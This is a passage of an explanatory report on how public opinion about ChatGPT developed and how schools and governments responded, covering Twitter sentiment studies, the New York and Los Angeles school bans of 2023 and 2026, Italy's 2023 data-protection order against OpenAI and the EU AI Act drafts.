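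Democrats have also become more worried about AI than Republicans. Republicans were more negative in YouGov's January 2023 poll, but in Pew's June 2026 survey 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were mostly concerned. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

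Americans are more pessimistic about AI than people in most other countries. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* places the United States, Canada, Australia and Britain among the more nervous and less excited countries. Ipsos has surveyed attitudes to AI in many countries each year since 2022, and its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) covers 32 of them. Worldwide, excitement and nervousness are now almost equally common, and people often feel both. Attitudes changed suddenly between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around ChatGPT's arrival, and have changed little since.

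### How well the tweets predicted later opinion

The early tweets were a poor guide to how opinion would develop, because the groups that were overrepresented on Twitter have since become more worried about AI. Adults under 30 were the least concerned age group in December 2022, at 29%, but by June 2026 only those aged 65 and over were more concerned. Democrats and people who leaned Democratic made up 61% of Twitter's most active users in Pew's study, and Democrats are now more worried than Republicans.

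Differences in tweets between languages were also a poor guide to survey answers. English was one of only two languages in which tweets about chatbots were more positive than ordinary tweets, yet the main English-speaking countries are now among the most nervous about AI. Japan is an exception, with relatively negative tweets and survey answers.

The tweets were a better guide to which subjects would worry people. Careers were the largest topic in the Adelaide team's sample from the first week, and 71% of Americans now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. But this worry predates ChatGPT. In Monmouth's polls, 72% of Americans in 2015 and 73% in January 2023 thought that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy. Three quarters of the tweets about careers were positive, so a reader of the tweets would have misjudged how most people felt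 about the subject.

None of the nine topics in that sample was about the environment or the pace of AI development, which are now prominent concerns. People could hardly have formed strong views on the pace after one week with one chatbot. People who joined the Twitter conversation later were slightly less approving. This fits the survey results better, since it could mean that the discussion was spreading from enthusiasts to a warier public, but the difference was small.

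## How schools and universities responded

The Los Angeles school district blocked ChatGPT on its networks on 12 December 2022, twelve days after the launch. New York City's education department did the same later that month, and the news spread in the first week of January. Fütterer and colleagues, whose large collection of tweets covers those weeks, suggest that the New York decision influenced public opinion, but their evidence is weak. There is also little sign that public opinion influenced the first bans, but it clearly played a part in 2026, when both districts again restricted students' use of AI.

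### Education in 16.8 million tweets

Fütterer and colleagues collected 16.8 million tweets from 5.5 million users in ChatGPT's first two months. They used BERTopic to find topics in about 521,000 of these tweets, all in English and not part of a conversation, and then sorted 527,000 retweets into the same topics. They grouped the resulting 128 topics by hand into 39 themes.

Education was the third-largest theme, with 8.3% of these tweets, behind general talk about AI (11.0%) and examples of questions and prompts (10.0%). It was the largest theme about a specific field, ahead of the arts (4.6%), programming (3.4%) and healthcare (1.8%). These percentages include retweets, which made up half of the total.

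The team added 34,732 replies to the education tweets and looked at the topics within the theme:

- 22% were about the opportunities and limits of ChatGPT in education generally.
- 18% were about students saving time or cheating with it.
- 16% were about its use in academic research.
- 10% were about bans.
- 7% were about whether it could pass exams.
- 2% were about how teachers could use it.

The 18% is not a count of people worried about cheating. To protect users' privacy, the team invented tweets to represent each topic. In one for this topic, someone is impressed that their brother produced a college essay in ten seconds.

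The 2% figure for teachers is probably too low. Fütterer and colleagues conclude that few people discussed how to use ChatGPT in lessons, but their largest topic also includes tweets about getting feedback from ChatGPT and preparing students to use it responsibly. The teacher topic seems to be mainly about saving teachers time, for example by having ChatGPT write worksheets.

VADER's sentiment scores varied a lot by topic. Tweets about the cost of education were 73% positive, mostly because people hoped AI would make learning cheaper. Tweets about whether ChatGPT could replicate students' papers were the most negative, at 72% negative. The team interprets this as people seeing ChatGPT as less original than human writers. But their example is a joke that no machine could match the charm of a paper by an undergraduate who skipped every class, written in "pure determination and desperation".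 Words like "desperation" may account for much of the negative score.

### What changed on 5 January

Positive tweets were the largest group in the education theme every day until 5 January 2023, when negative tweets outnumbered them. According to Fütterer and colleagues, New York City announced its ban that day.

Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* reports that officials confirmed the block on Tuesday, 3 January. A spokeswoman said the department had put it in place in December after schools asked for it, according to Government Technology's *New York City Department of Education Bans ChatGPT*. News outlets were still covering the story on 6 January, when BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported it. A reaction to the block could therefore have peaked on 5 January, but the two-day gap after officials confirmed it also leaves room for other causes.

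The date when negative tweets overtook positive ones is also a poor measure of any effect. The lead of positive tweets had been shrinking since the launch. If it had started at 36 percentage points and shrunk by one point a day, it would have disappeared on 5 January even if New York had done nothing. After the crossover, the largest group alternated among positive, neutral and negative tweets.

### Did the ban turn people against ChatGPT?

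Some of the negative tweets were probably attacks on the ban. One of the team's two representative tweets for this topic calls New York's decision short-sighted and compares it to banning calculators. A testing researcher also called the block a "knee-jerk reaction" (Klein, 2023, *New York City Blocks ChatGPT at Schools. Should Other Districts Follow?*), and a Brooklyn history teacher told Chalkbeat that people had once had the same fears about Google.

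VADER can't distinguish such objections from attacks on ChatGPT, as the invented tweets about a school ban showed. Fütterer and colleagues removed hashtags before scoring, but "banned" and "cheating" remained wherever people wrote them as ordinary words.

The subject alone could have tipped the balance. Tweets about bans were 44.1% negative and 30.6% positive, a gap of 13.5 points. Suppose positive tweets led by L points in the rest of the education theme, and a share b of the day's tweets was about bans. Negative tweets would outnumber positive ones overall if

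b > L / (L + 13.5)

For a lead of 5 points, bans would have to account for more than 27% of education tweets. They made up 10% over the whole two months, but the New York news dominated the topic, so a share above 27% in the first week of January is quite possible. Negative tweets could then have taken the lead even if nobody's opinion of ChatGPT had worsened.

New people kept joining the discussion, and the number of tweets a day grew from a little over 100,000 in early December to more than 550,000 at the end of January. The shift in who was tweeting could also have lowered the average. Fütterer and colleagues say the drop may partly reflect a broader range of authors.

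The school calendar is another possible cause. New York's schools reopened after the winter holidays on the day the news broke, and many other American schools returned that week. Teachers who had paid little attention to ChatGPT in December now had essays to set and mark. In the same week, a leading AI conference added to the news about bans by announcing that it would not accept papers with text written by ChatGPT.

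The crossing on 5 January did not appear in a different dataset. Li, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT in education: A discourse analysis of worries and concerns on social media*, used Twitter-roBERTa to label 247,484 English tweets about ChatGPT and education, posted from December to March. Positive tweets outnumbered negative ones throughout. The study links some of the negative tweets to the January bans, and Twitter-roBERTa tends to label too few tweets negative, so the result doesn't rule out a real change. But it does suggest that the crossing depended on the scoring program or the choice of tweets.

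The possible causes predict different patterns, so researchers could test them.

| Possible cause | What should have happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The ban made people think worse of ChatGPT | The same people became less favorable, even in tweets on other subjects | Hand-code the stance of accounts that tweeted both before and after 3 January |
| People disliked the ban | Many negative tweets attacked the education department | Hand-code the target of each negative tweet |
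| Words such as "banned" lowered the scores | The drop disappears without those words | Replace them with neutral words and score the tweets again |
| New people joined | Earlier users stayed as positive as before | Compare accounts by the date of their first tweet |
| Schools reopened | Sentiment fell wherever term began, with or without a ban | Compare places with different term dates |

To measure the size of any sudden change, they could fit a line to the daily lead of positive over negative tweets and allow it to jump when the news broke:

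lead on day t = a + b × t + c × after

Here "after" is 0 before 3 January and 1 from then on, b is the slope of the gradual decline, and c is the jump. Fitting the same model to tweets about a subject unrelated to schools, such as programming, would show whether those jumped too. If only education tweets jumped, the cause probably had something to do with schools, though it could still be the start of term.

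Most of these checks need only the team's existing data, but comparing places would be difficult because only about 1% of the tweets had a known location. For now, it is reasonable to guess that the ban influenced opinion. It is less likely that opinion led to the ban, because New York blocked ChatGPT in December, when tweets about education were still mostly positive.

### Worries about ChatGPT in education

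To find out what people were worried about, Li and colleagues searched for tweets containing "ChatGPT" and at least one of 14 words such as "school", "exam" and "homework". The resulting tweets were 28% positive, 52% neutral and 20% negative. The team sorted the 16,011 negative tweets that weren't retweets into 200 topics, then two of the researchers placed each topic in a broader category.

The five most common concerns were cheating, harm to learning, ChatGPT's mistakes and other limits, policy and social questions, and jobs. In early December, people wrote about the disruption of education and the loss of skills. They began discussing policy in early January, after New York's block, and jobs later that month, when ChatGPT passed business and law exams.

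The largest peak of negative tweets, on 28 March, came with the open letter calling for a pause in AI development and had little to do with schools. One of the 14 search words was "learning", which also finds tweets about machine learning, so the search for education tweets would have picked up some of the general argument about AI.

Some of the tweets counted as concerns did not express concern about ChatGPT. Two of them criticize schools. In one, from the category on harm to learning, the user writes that if ChatGPT can solve a curriculum, "you're not teaching critical thinking anyway". In the other, the user complains that school administrators are too worried about ChatGPT to teach real skills. In a third tweet, a student asks why ChatGPT is at capacity just when they need help with their homework.

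A few accounts were responsible for much of the negativity. The team's data contain 33,517 retweets of negative tweets, and at least 9,042 of them (27%) were of 11 tweets by one person working in education. The five most retweeted accounts together received about 44% of the retweets. The count of negative tweets would therefore be a large overestimate of how many people had independent worries.

Politicians and government bodies were rare in these conversations. Only one of the 30 most retweeted accounts belonged to a politician, and the accounts people mentioned were mostly those of technology companies, professors and news outlets. Li and colleagues conclude that Twitter users weren't actively discussing government oversight. Their search could have missed such a discussion, because it only found tweets containing a word about education, but people who were upset about ChatGPT in schools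 do not seem to have been addressing those who could make rules about it.

### Interviews and a week of trials

Li and colleagues cite another group of education researchers as agreeing with them. This group combined tweets with interviews and tests of ChatGPT. They collected 2,330 tweets about ChatGPT and education from 23 December to 6 January, a period that includes the New York news. Their software classed 5% of the sentiment as positive, 2.5% as negative and 92.5% as neither. The last figure may be so high because the percentages count words, and most words in any English text are neither positive nor negative. The researchers suggested that most people might have been undecided, which seems less likely.

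Both examples have familiar problems. The positive one begins "As a language model trained by OpenAI, I'm constantly amazed", so ChatGPT almost certainly wrote it. The negative one is from a writing instructor who objects to "reactionary teaching", which sounds more like criticism of other teachers than of the chatbot.

The 19 people interviewed for one study, including teachers, students and developers, had all written publicly about using ChatGPT in education. Most thought ChatGPT could help people learn, but they worried about mistakes, plagiarism, privacy and lazy thinking. One student in China had grown attached to it as a patient tutor. When she found it had given her false information about an article, she felt as if she had lost a good teacher. People who blog about a new tool are likely to be keener on it than most people, so their worries are more informative than their enthusiasm.

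In the trials, three experienced educators used ChatGPT for a week and met daily to compare results. They ran a paragraph it had written through an AI-text detector, which correctly identified it. After they added one word, "amazing", the detector's estimated probability that the text was fake dropped to 24%. This was only one paragraph and one early detector, but it shows that avoiding detection could take very little effort and that punishing a student on such evidence would be risky.

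They also each asked ChatGPT, in identical words, to compare ten educational chatbots. One got a neat table of ten, while the other two got seven each, with older information. The researchers saw this as a question of fairness between students. ChatGPT normally picks its words partly at random, so one person asking three times could have seen the same differences. Either way, the variation is a problem for a teacher who wants to give a class the same material.

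The researchers concluded that schools should find ways to use ChatGPT safely instead of banning it.

### What teachers and students told pollsters

Most early surveys of students were small or local. Fütterer and colleagues mention surveys of 50 engineering students in Abu Dhabi, 2,100 students at a university in Ghana and 288 people in India. A few larger surveys give a better idea of what was happening in classrooms.

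In February 2023, while the bans in New York and Los Angeles were still in force, the Walton Family Foundation commissioned a survey of about 1,000 American schoolteachers and 1,000 students aged 12 to 17. In the survey, 51% of the teachers had used ChatGPT, compared with 33% of the students. 38% of the teachers had let students use it, and 10% had caught students using it without permission. These results are hard to reconcile with the picture of cheating students and alarmed teachers in many early tweets and in news about universities, although teachers can only report the cheating they notice.

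In a survey for Common Sense Media, a charity concerned with children and technology, 58% of students said in March and April that they had used ChatGPT, and 38% said they had used it for schoolwork without a teacher's permission. But in a Pew Research Center survey that autumn, only 13% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they had used it for schoolwork at all. Use probably didn't fall that much in six months. The two surveys used different recruitment methods and different questions, and Pew's random sample probably represents teenagers as a whole better.

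Malmström, Stöhr and Ou (2023) surveyed 5,894 university students in Sweden in April and May. About 60% opposed a ban on chatbots in education, but about the same share considered it cheating to use one in an exam. Many students evidently wanted rules about particular uses rather than a complete ban.

### The first bans

Early on, school authorities blocked ChatGPT on their networks, while universities, which can't easily control what adults do on their laptops, changed their plagiarism rules.

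| Date | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2022 | Los Angeles Unified School District blocks ChatGPT | to protect academic honesty while it assesses risks and benefits |
| December 2022, confirmed 3 January 2023 | New York City blocks ChatGPT on school devices and networks | harm to learning, and the safety and accuracy of its content |
| January and February 2023 | New South Wales, Queensland and other Australian states block it in public schools | to allow time to review whether and how students can use it safely |
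| 27 January 2023 | Sciences Po, a university in Paris, forbids students to use it without saying so, except under a teacher's supervision | fraud and plagiarism |
| February 2023 | The University of Hong Kong prohibits AI tools in coursework without an instructor's written consent | it treats unapproved use as plagiarism |
| May 2023 | New York City reverses its ban | ChatGPT's potential to help students and teachers, and its place in future jobs |

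Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland also blocked ChatGPT, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). South Australia left it available so students could learn about it.

New York's ban was narrower than many tweets implied. Schools could ask for access to study the technology, and students could still use ChatGPT at home or on their phones with a mobile connection. The ban could protect work done in class, but it did little about homework. The department's spokeswoman told Chalkbeat that ChatGPT "does not build critical-thinking and problem-solving skills".

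None of these stated reasons involved polls, petitions or social media. The closest was the New York spokeswoman's remark that schools had asked for the block, but that request came from within the school system. Officials may still have noticed the excitement online, or the news stories about it, without saying so. But ChatGPT could do much of their students' homework, which was an obvious reason to act regardless of public opinion.

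The reversal came in May, when the city's schools chancellor, David Banks, wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for students and teachers. Critics had said much the same in January, so he may have heard their arguments. But he did not claim that parents or the public had changed their minds, and national surveys suggest that concern about AI was rising that year.

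### From bans to guidance

During 2023, governments and international bodies began to publish advice for schools. In a March statement, England's Department for Education described AI as a way to reduce teachers' workload and warned about cheating and risks to pupils' personal data. In July, the Russell Group of 24 leading British universities agreed on principles for teaching students and staff to use AI well. Australia's education ministers approved a national framework in October, so the states that had blocked ChatGPT at the start of the year were preparing to let students use such tools in 2024.

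UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, published its guidance in September. It asked governments to protect students' data and to set a minimum age of 13 for using AI tools in class. Earlier that year it had surveyed more than 450 schools and universities and found that fewer than 10% had a policy or formal guidance on generative AI. Most institutions had no rules yet, so the bans that attracted so much attention online were not typical.

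The US Department of Education consulted the public for its May 2023 report on AI, but it held the listening sessions in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. More than 700 people attended.

School districts were slow to set AI policies. Education Week (2025) found that many had introduced them by October 2025, while many others had yet to deal with AI systematically. Los Angeles changed course particularly often. It brought ChatGPT back, then launched its own chatbot and shut it down, according to Tech Policy Press' *Across the US, School Districts Wrestle With Classroom AI Policy*. By the 2025–26 school year, its students aged 13 and over could use approved AI tools if they had taken a lesson on responsible use.

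### New restrictions in 2026

On 2 September 2026, New York City and Los Angeles both announced that they were restricting students' use of generative AI for a year.

New York's rules cover nearly 600,000 students, two thirds of the total, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). These students range from two-year-olds up to eighth graders, most of whom are 13 or 14. Up to 50,000 high-school students can take part in trials of five AI programs, none of them chatbots, and all high-school students will have two lessons a year about AI. The rules allow exceptions for students with disabilities and those learning English. Teachers may use AI to plan lessons but not to grade work.

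In Los Angeles, the restriction applies to all of the district's roughly 378,000 students, but only on district devices and accounts. It surprised even school board members. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reported that senior administrators had imposed it on their own authority, in the spirit of the board's June vote to limit screen time.

New York's decision followed months of organised pressure. The main steps were:

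- In late 2025, parents, teachers and students formed a coalition for a two-year halt, and Haimson, in *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, addressed a petition to the incoming mayor.
- In March 2026, the education department proposed a system of traffic lights that would have left most decisions about student use to individual teachers.
- After a strong backlash, the department paused the plan. The schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that it had "missed the mark".
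- In June, 29 members of the City Council asked for an immediate pause, as Fordham (2026) reported. They complained that the draft did not address risks to learning, critical thinking and mental health.

New York City officials said public feedback had influenced them. At the announcement, council member Rita Joseph told parents, "You signed petitions. You filled our inboxes. Government listened," according to the NYC Mayor's Office transcript, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026). Another council member, Lincoln Restler, described dozens of complaints from parents whose children were learning to read by talking to an AI program. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said the policy reflected what parents, students and teachers had told the city since March.

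The department proposed loose rules, then returned with strict ones after people objected. This sequence supports the politicians' claim that they listened. The campaigners still did not get everything they wanted, since they had asked for two years and no trials in high schools.

The effect of the campaign in Los Angeles is less clear. Parents came to a committee meeting to demand a moratorium and learned there that the district already had one. *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale) reports that they rewrote their speeches on the spot. The chief academic officer explained that AI is "an emerging technology" and that the district wanted to keep teaching and learning at the center of its decisions. But the June vote on screen time came amid growing concern from parents, and *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) attributes both cities' policies to parents' worries about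 technology in schools.

Like the Twitter users of 2022, organised parents are not a cross-section of the public. One important difference is that the parents sent their complaints to the officials responsible.

### The reasons then and now

| | 2022–23 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the districts restricted | ChatGPT | generative AI tools for students, including those built into other products |
| Main reasons | cheating, wrong answers, harm to critical thinking | harm to thinking skills, loss of human contact, privacy, companies' motives, too little independent evidence |
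| Who New York officials said had asked for it | schools | parents, teachers and other residents |
| Length | no fixed end | one year, then a review |

Concern about critical thinking is the clearest link between the two periods. In January 2023, New York objected that ChatGPT gave quick answers without building skills. In 2026, Samuels said that children learn by struggling with hard problems and that no app could do this for them. Los Angeles also gave much the same justification both times. In December 2022 it was assessing risks and benefits, and in 2026 a spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the restrictions would apply while the district reviewed safeguards and the use of AI in teaching.

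Cheating and wrong answers were no longer the main concerns. When a reporter at the New York announcement pointed out that students were using AI at home to cheat, Samuels replied that the city would keep supporting teachers and talking to parents. Officials talked much more about the companies. Mamdani said the only studies he had seen showing benefits for younger students came from companies that would profit. Few schools had contracts for generative AI in 2023, but by 2026 New York had to remove or disable the AI features of more than 38 products it had previously allowed.

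The two sides disagree partly about whether schools need evidence that AI helps before they use it. Banks had wanted schools to explore the technology because students would need it at work, while Mamdani wants evidence that it helps young children before they use it in class. The research doesn't settle this. According to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026), some studies have found that AI tutors improve learning, while others have linked essay writing with AI to weaker critical thinking. The lack of good evidence for young children is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that AI harms them, and a district that keeps AI out of its classrooms will learn little about whether it works there. New York's trials can provide some information, but only about high-school students.

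Enforcement is harder than it was in 2023, because a school can no longer get rid of generative AI by blocking one website. Google now puts AI summaries above its search results, and Los Angeles has had to tell students not to interact with them. Victor Lee, an education researcher at Stanford, told Klein that it may be impossible to switch the technology off for a whole school. Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group in New York, called that "a lazy argument" for not trying, and thinks restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features.

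Students can still use chatbots at home on their own devices, as they could in January 2023. Los Angeles has no rule about this yet, though its software blocks AI on a personal device if the student is logged in to a school account. A Los Angeles school board committee is due to meet until April 2027 to work out a longer-term policy. New York has asked a group of students, parents, teachers and experts to recommend what to do when its year is over.

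## How governments responded

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. People discussed the decision on Twitter in a dozen languages. In the same months, European lawmakers drafted rules for the kind of model behind ChatGPT, and members of the US Congress began asking whether they should regulate it too.

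There is good evidence that officials made these decisions in response to ChatGPT itself, after trying it or hearing about its faults, and that Italy's order changed what people talked about. There is hardly any evidence that public opinion guided the officials, who might have done much the same if nobody had tweeted about ChatGPT.

### Why Italy acted

On 20 March 2023, a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI confirmed that strangers might also have seen subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their credit cards. The Italian authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry after press reports of the bug, according to its later decision to fine OpenAI, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

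Ten days after the bug, the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed an urgent order. Diffchecker's *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023*, which sets two English translations of it side by side, gives four findings:

- OpenAI did not tell users, or other people whose data it had collected, what it did with the data.
- It had no suitable legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models.
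- The information ChatGPT gave did not always match the facts, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate personal data.
- It did not check users' ages, although its own terms required them to be at least 13.

Stanzione concluded that OpenAI had broken five articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. One of his findings concerned inaccuracy, which was also a common complaint on Twitter. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate, so a wrong answer about a living person, unlike one about history, may break the law as well as fail the user.

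The order restricted the processing of data about people in Italy but did not mention banning ChatGPT. OpenAI cut off Italian users because a chatbot can't answer a message without processing it. The company had 20 days to reply and faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *ChatGPT silenced by the Garante* (2023).

Stanzione acted alone, under a rule for cases too urgent to wait for a meeting of the authority's board. The board approved the order on 8 April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The lawyer Carlo Blengino objected, in a mailing-list message quoted by Benedetto (2023), that the order gave no reasons for such extreme urgency. ChatGPT had been available for four months when Stanzione issued the order, and three of the four findings concerned practices that dated from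 its launch or earlier. The order doesn't mention the bug, although AGI's news report *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) did when the decision became public on 31 March.

The first factual statement in the Garante's order is that there had been numerous media reports about how ChatGPT worked. The lawyers Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, likewise describe the order as following months of "vast media coverage". The mention of media reports is the closest the Garante came to citing a public reaction, since the order does not refer to complaints from the public, opinion polls or social media. But press coverage can alert a regulator to a fault even in a product that most users like.

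Some people saw the order as part of a wider alarm about AI. On 28 March, two days before Stanzione signed it, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, had published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Scudiero (2023), in *La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante*, wrote that Stanzione had in effect granted Musk's request.

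The two demands had little in common apart from their timing. The letter concerned future models everywhere, whatever data their makers used, while the Garante restricted an existing service in one country until the company complied with privacy law. The inquiry began with a bug that predated the letter. The Garante is independent of the government, and its order did not reflect a general decision by Italian politicians to stop ChatGPT. Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, called the block disproportionate within days.

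### Conditions for ChatGPT's return

On 11 April the board agreed to suspend the restriction if OpenAI met nine conditions, most of them by the end of the month. The company had to explain to both users and people who had never used ChatGPT how it trained its models on personal data, and let both groups object. It also had to let people correct false information about themselves, or have it deleted if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI could no longer rely on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. It needed either their consent or a "legitimate interest", a GDPR term for a business need that outweighs the effect on the people concerned.

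OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI told customers it had "addressed or clarified" the Garante's concerns. The company told the Garante that it had published a new privacy notice, chosen legitimate interest as its legal basis and created an online form for objections. Users also had to declare their age.

OpenAI had not found a way to correct what ChatGPT said about people. It told the authority it was still researching the problem, and offered the objection form and an email address in the meantime. The order gave Italians new rights over their data and a clearer explanation of how OpenAI used it, but it did not make ChatGPT's answers more accurate.

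Age checks were also hard to get right. In early April, Scudiero had pointed out the paradox that OpenAI might need more AI and more personal data to find out how old its users were. In September, OpenAI proposed using Yoti, a British firm that can estimate a person's age from a selfie with an average error of 1.79 years, so the software could easily mistake an 11-year-old for a 13-year-old. Yoti also offered to check identity documents, which is more reliable but requires users to hand over more information.

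The last condition was a public information campaign on radio, television and the internet and in newspapers, with content agreed in advance with the Garante. This was the clearest case of officials trying to change how the public saw ChatGPT. The campaign was meant to tell people that OpenAI had probably collected their data and that they could ask for its deletion.

OpenAI's version consisted of an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in *La Repubblica*, notices in two newspapers and a page on its website. The company also proposed an educational video. The Garante objected strongly that OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it beforehand. When OpenAI offered to add radio and television messages, the Garante replied that the plans still fell short of its expectations and would probably not reach the intended audience.

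Regulators in France, Spain, Germany and other countries considered similar action, according to Compliance Week, but none of them blocked ChatGPT. Italy's order still affected users outside Italy, because OpenAI made its form for objecting and requesting deletion available across Europe.

### A fine that did not last

The Garante, Italy's privacy watchdog, fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced on 20 December. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. It also penalized the company for failing to report the March 2023 bug, the missing age checks and the inadequate information campaign, and ordered a new campaign lasting six months.

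On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the whole decision, ruling that the Garante no longer had the power to make it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company with a base in an EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator, while a company without one can face separate cases in every member state. OpenAI had no European base when it launched ChatGPT. It founded an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and Ireland's regulator recognized the subsidiary as its European base on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened its case three weeks before that recognition but did not decide it until November.

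The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before February 2024, and had sent Ireland only the files on continuing violations. The judge, Damiana Colla, rejected this distinction. She relied on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless there is already a final decision. She added that the Garante's approach would require a court to examine the substance of a violation, to see whether it had ended, before deciding which authority was competent to examine it.

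Colla did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up that question. The judgment also did not concern the emergency order of March 2023, which the Garante issued long before the Irish recognition. The annulment therefore does not show that Italy had no right to restrict ChatGPT.

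Legal scholars writing for the European Law Blog in *Establish, Then Escape* found the court's reasoning on competence unpersuasive and warned of a gap in enforcement when a company first launches a product. A company could start without a European base, attract complaints from national regulators, and then move the cases to a country of its choice by opening an office there. How serious this gap is depends on what the Irish regulator does with the files. The fine had been the only one under the GDPR for the launch of a generative AI product. In March 2026 the Garante could still appeal, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

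### How tweets changed after the order

The news from Italy spread well beyond Italian speakers. Murayama and colleagues collected tweets in 14 languages and looked for words more typical of the period from 15 February to 2 May 2023 than of earlier months. Words for Italy stood out in every language except Japanese and Korean. A topic with the keywords "italy, privacy, ban" was among the five largest in at least seven languages, including Spanish, French, German, Turkish and Arabic. However, even the largest topics contained less than 1% of the tweets in each language.

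The Italian data clearly reflected the order. Typical words included "garante", "gdpr" and "vpn", a tool that can make a user appear to be in another country. Three of the five most common topics in the text extracted from Italian screenshots were about blocked access. Murayama and colleagues treat this text as questions to ChatGPT, but some of it probably came from screenshots of the notice OpenAI showed to Italian visitors.

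Italy was also the most frequent specific topic of April 2023 in the mostly English tweets that Koonchanok and colleagues studied, ahead of cybersecurity and education. It was not in the top five in March or May. They link its April ranking to the reversal of the ban, but ChatGPT didn't return until 28 April, so most of that month's tweets about Italy were more likely about the block and the negotiations.

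It is much less clear that the order made people think worse of ChatGPT. Murayama and colleagues report that sentiment fell in several languages, especially European ones. They attribute the drop to the Italian ban but date the drop to 29 March, a day before Stanzione signed the order and two days before the public heard of it.

One possible explanation is that the team smoothed its daily scores. If each point on a graph is the average of seven days centred on that date, a sudden drop on 31 March begins to show on 28 March. If the scores are not smoothed, the open letter is a better explanation, since it came out on 28 March. Li and colleagues found their largest peak of negative tweets about education that day and linked it to the letter.

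The letter also seems a more likely explanation for the drop than the Garante's action, because sentiment fell for image generators and language models as well as chatbots. The Garante had acted only against ChatGPT, while the letter was about AI in general and warned of machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Faked pictures of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket, made with the image generator Midjourney, had also gone viral a few days earlier.

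Italian tweets about chatbots already scored around −0.5 before the order, but the order might explain why their average for the whole period was about 0.1 lower, at −0.599. Suppose the average was exactly −0.5 before the order and a share p of all the tweets came after it. The later tweets would then have to average

−0.5 − 0.099 / p

The average score after the order would have to be about −0.75 if 40% of the tweets came after it, and almost −1, the lowest possible score, if only 20% did. So a real fall after the order is plausible only if a large share of the Italian tweets came from those last five weeks. That may well be true, because the block attracted so much attention.

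As with New York's school ban, some of the negative tweets may have been attacks on the block, so a lower score would still not show that Italians had turned against ChatGPT. So many Italians wrote about VPNs that at least some of them must have wanted to keep using ChatGPT.

Any damage to sentiment on English-language Twitter seems to have been brief. In the data Koonchanok and colleagues used, negative tweets were less common in June than in December.

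### Europe's AI Act before and after ChatGPT

The European Union was already writing a law on AI, the AI Act, when ChatGPT appeared, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. The European Commission's draft, proposed in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended use. Software for choosing job applicants, for example, counted as high-risk and would have to meet strict requirements, while a spam filter would not. A system like ChatGPT is hard to place in such a scheme because it has no single purpose and can both screen job applications and write poems.

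ChatGPT cannot have influenced the national governments' version of the EU's AI Act. The governments adopted it in the Council of the EU on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch, but their ambassadors had approved the text on 18 November. That text had a chapter on "general purpose AI" and gave question answering and translation as examples of what such systems do. The European Parliament adopted its version on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. The table compares the two texts with the law that the Council and Parliament then negotiated.

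| | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | general-purpose AI systems that could have high-risk uses | all foundation models, meaning large models adaptable to many tasks | all general-purpose AI models, with some exceptions for open-source ones |
| Can a developer avoid them by excluding high-risk uses? | yes, in good faith | no | no |
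| Main duties | high-risk requirements, which the Commission would adapt later | reduce foreseeable risks, check training data, document and register the model | document the model, respect copyright, publish a summary of the training data |
| Extra duties | none for text generators as such | generative models: disclose AI-made content, prevent illegal content, summarize copyrighted training data | the most powerful models: test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents |

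The Council would have let OpenAI avoid most of these duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions. Parliament removed that option and wrote duties much better suited to a chatbot.

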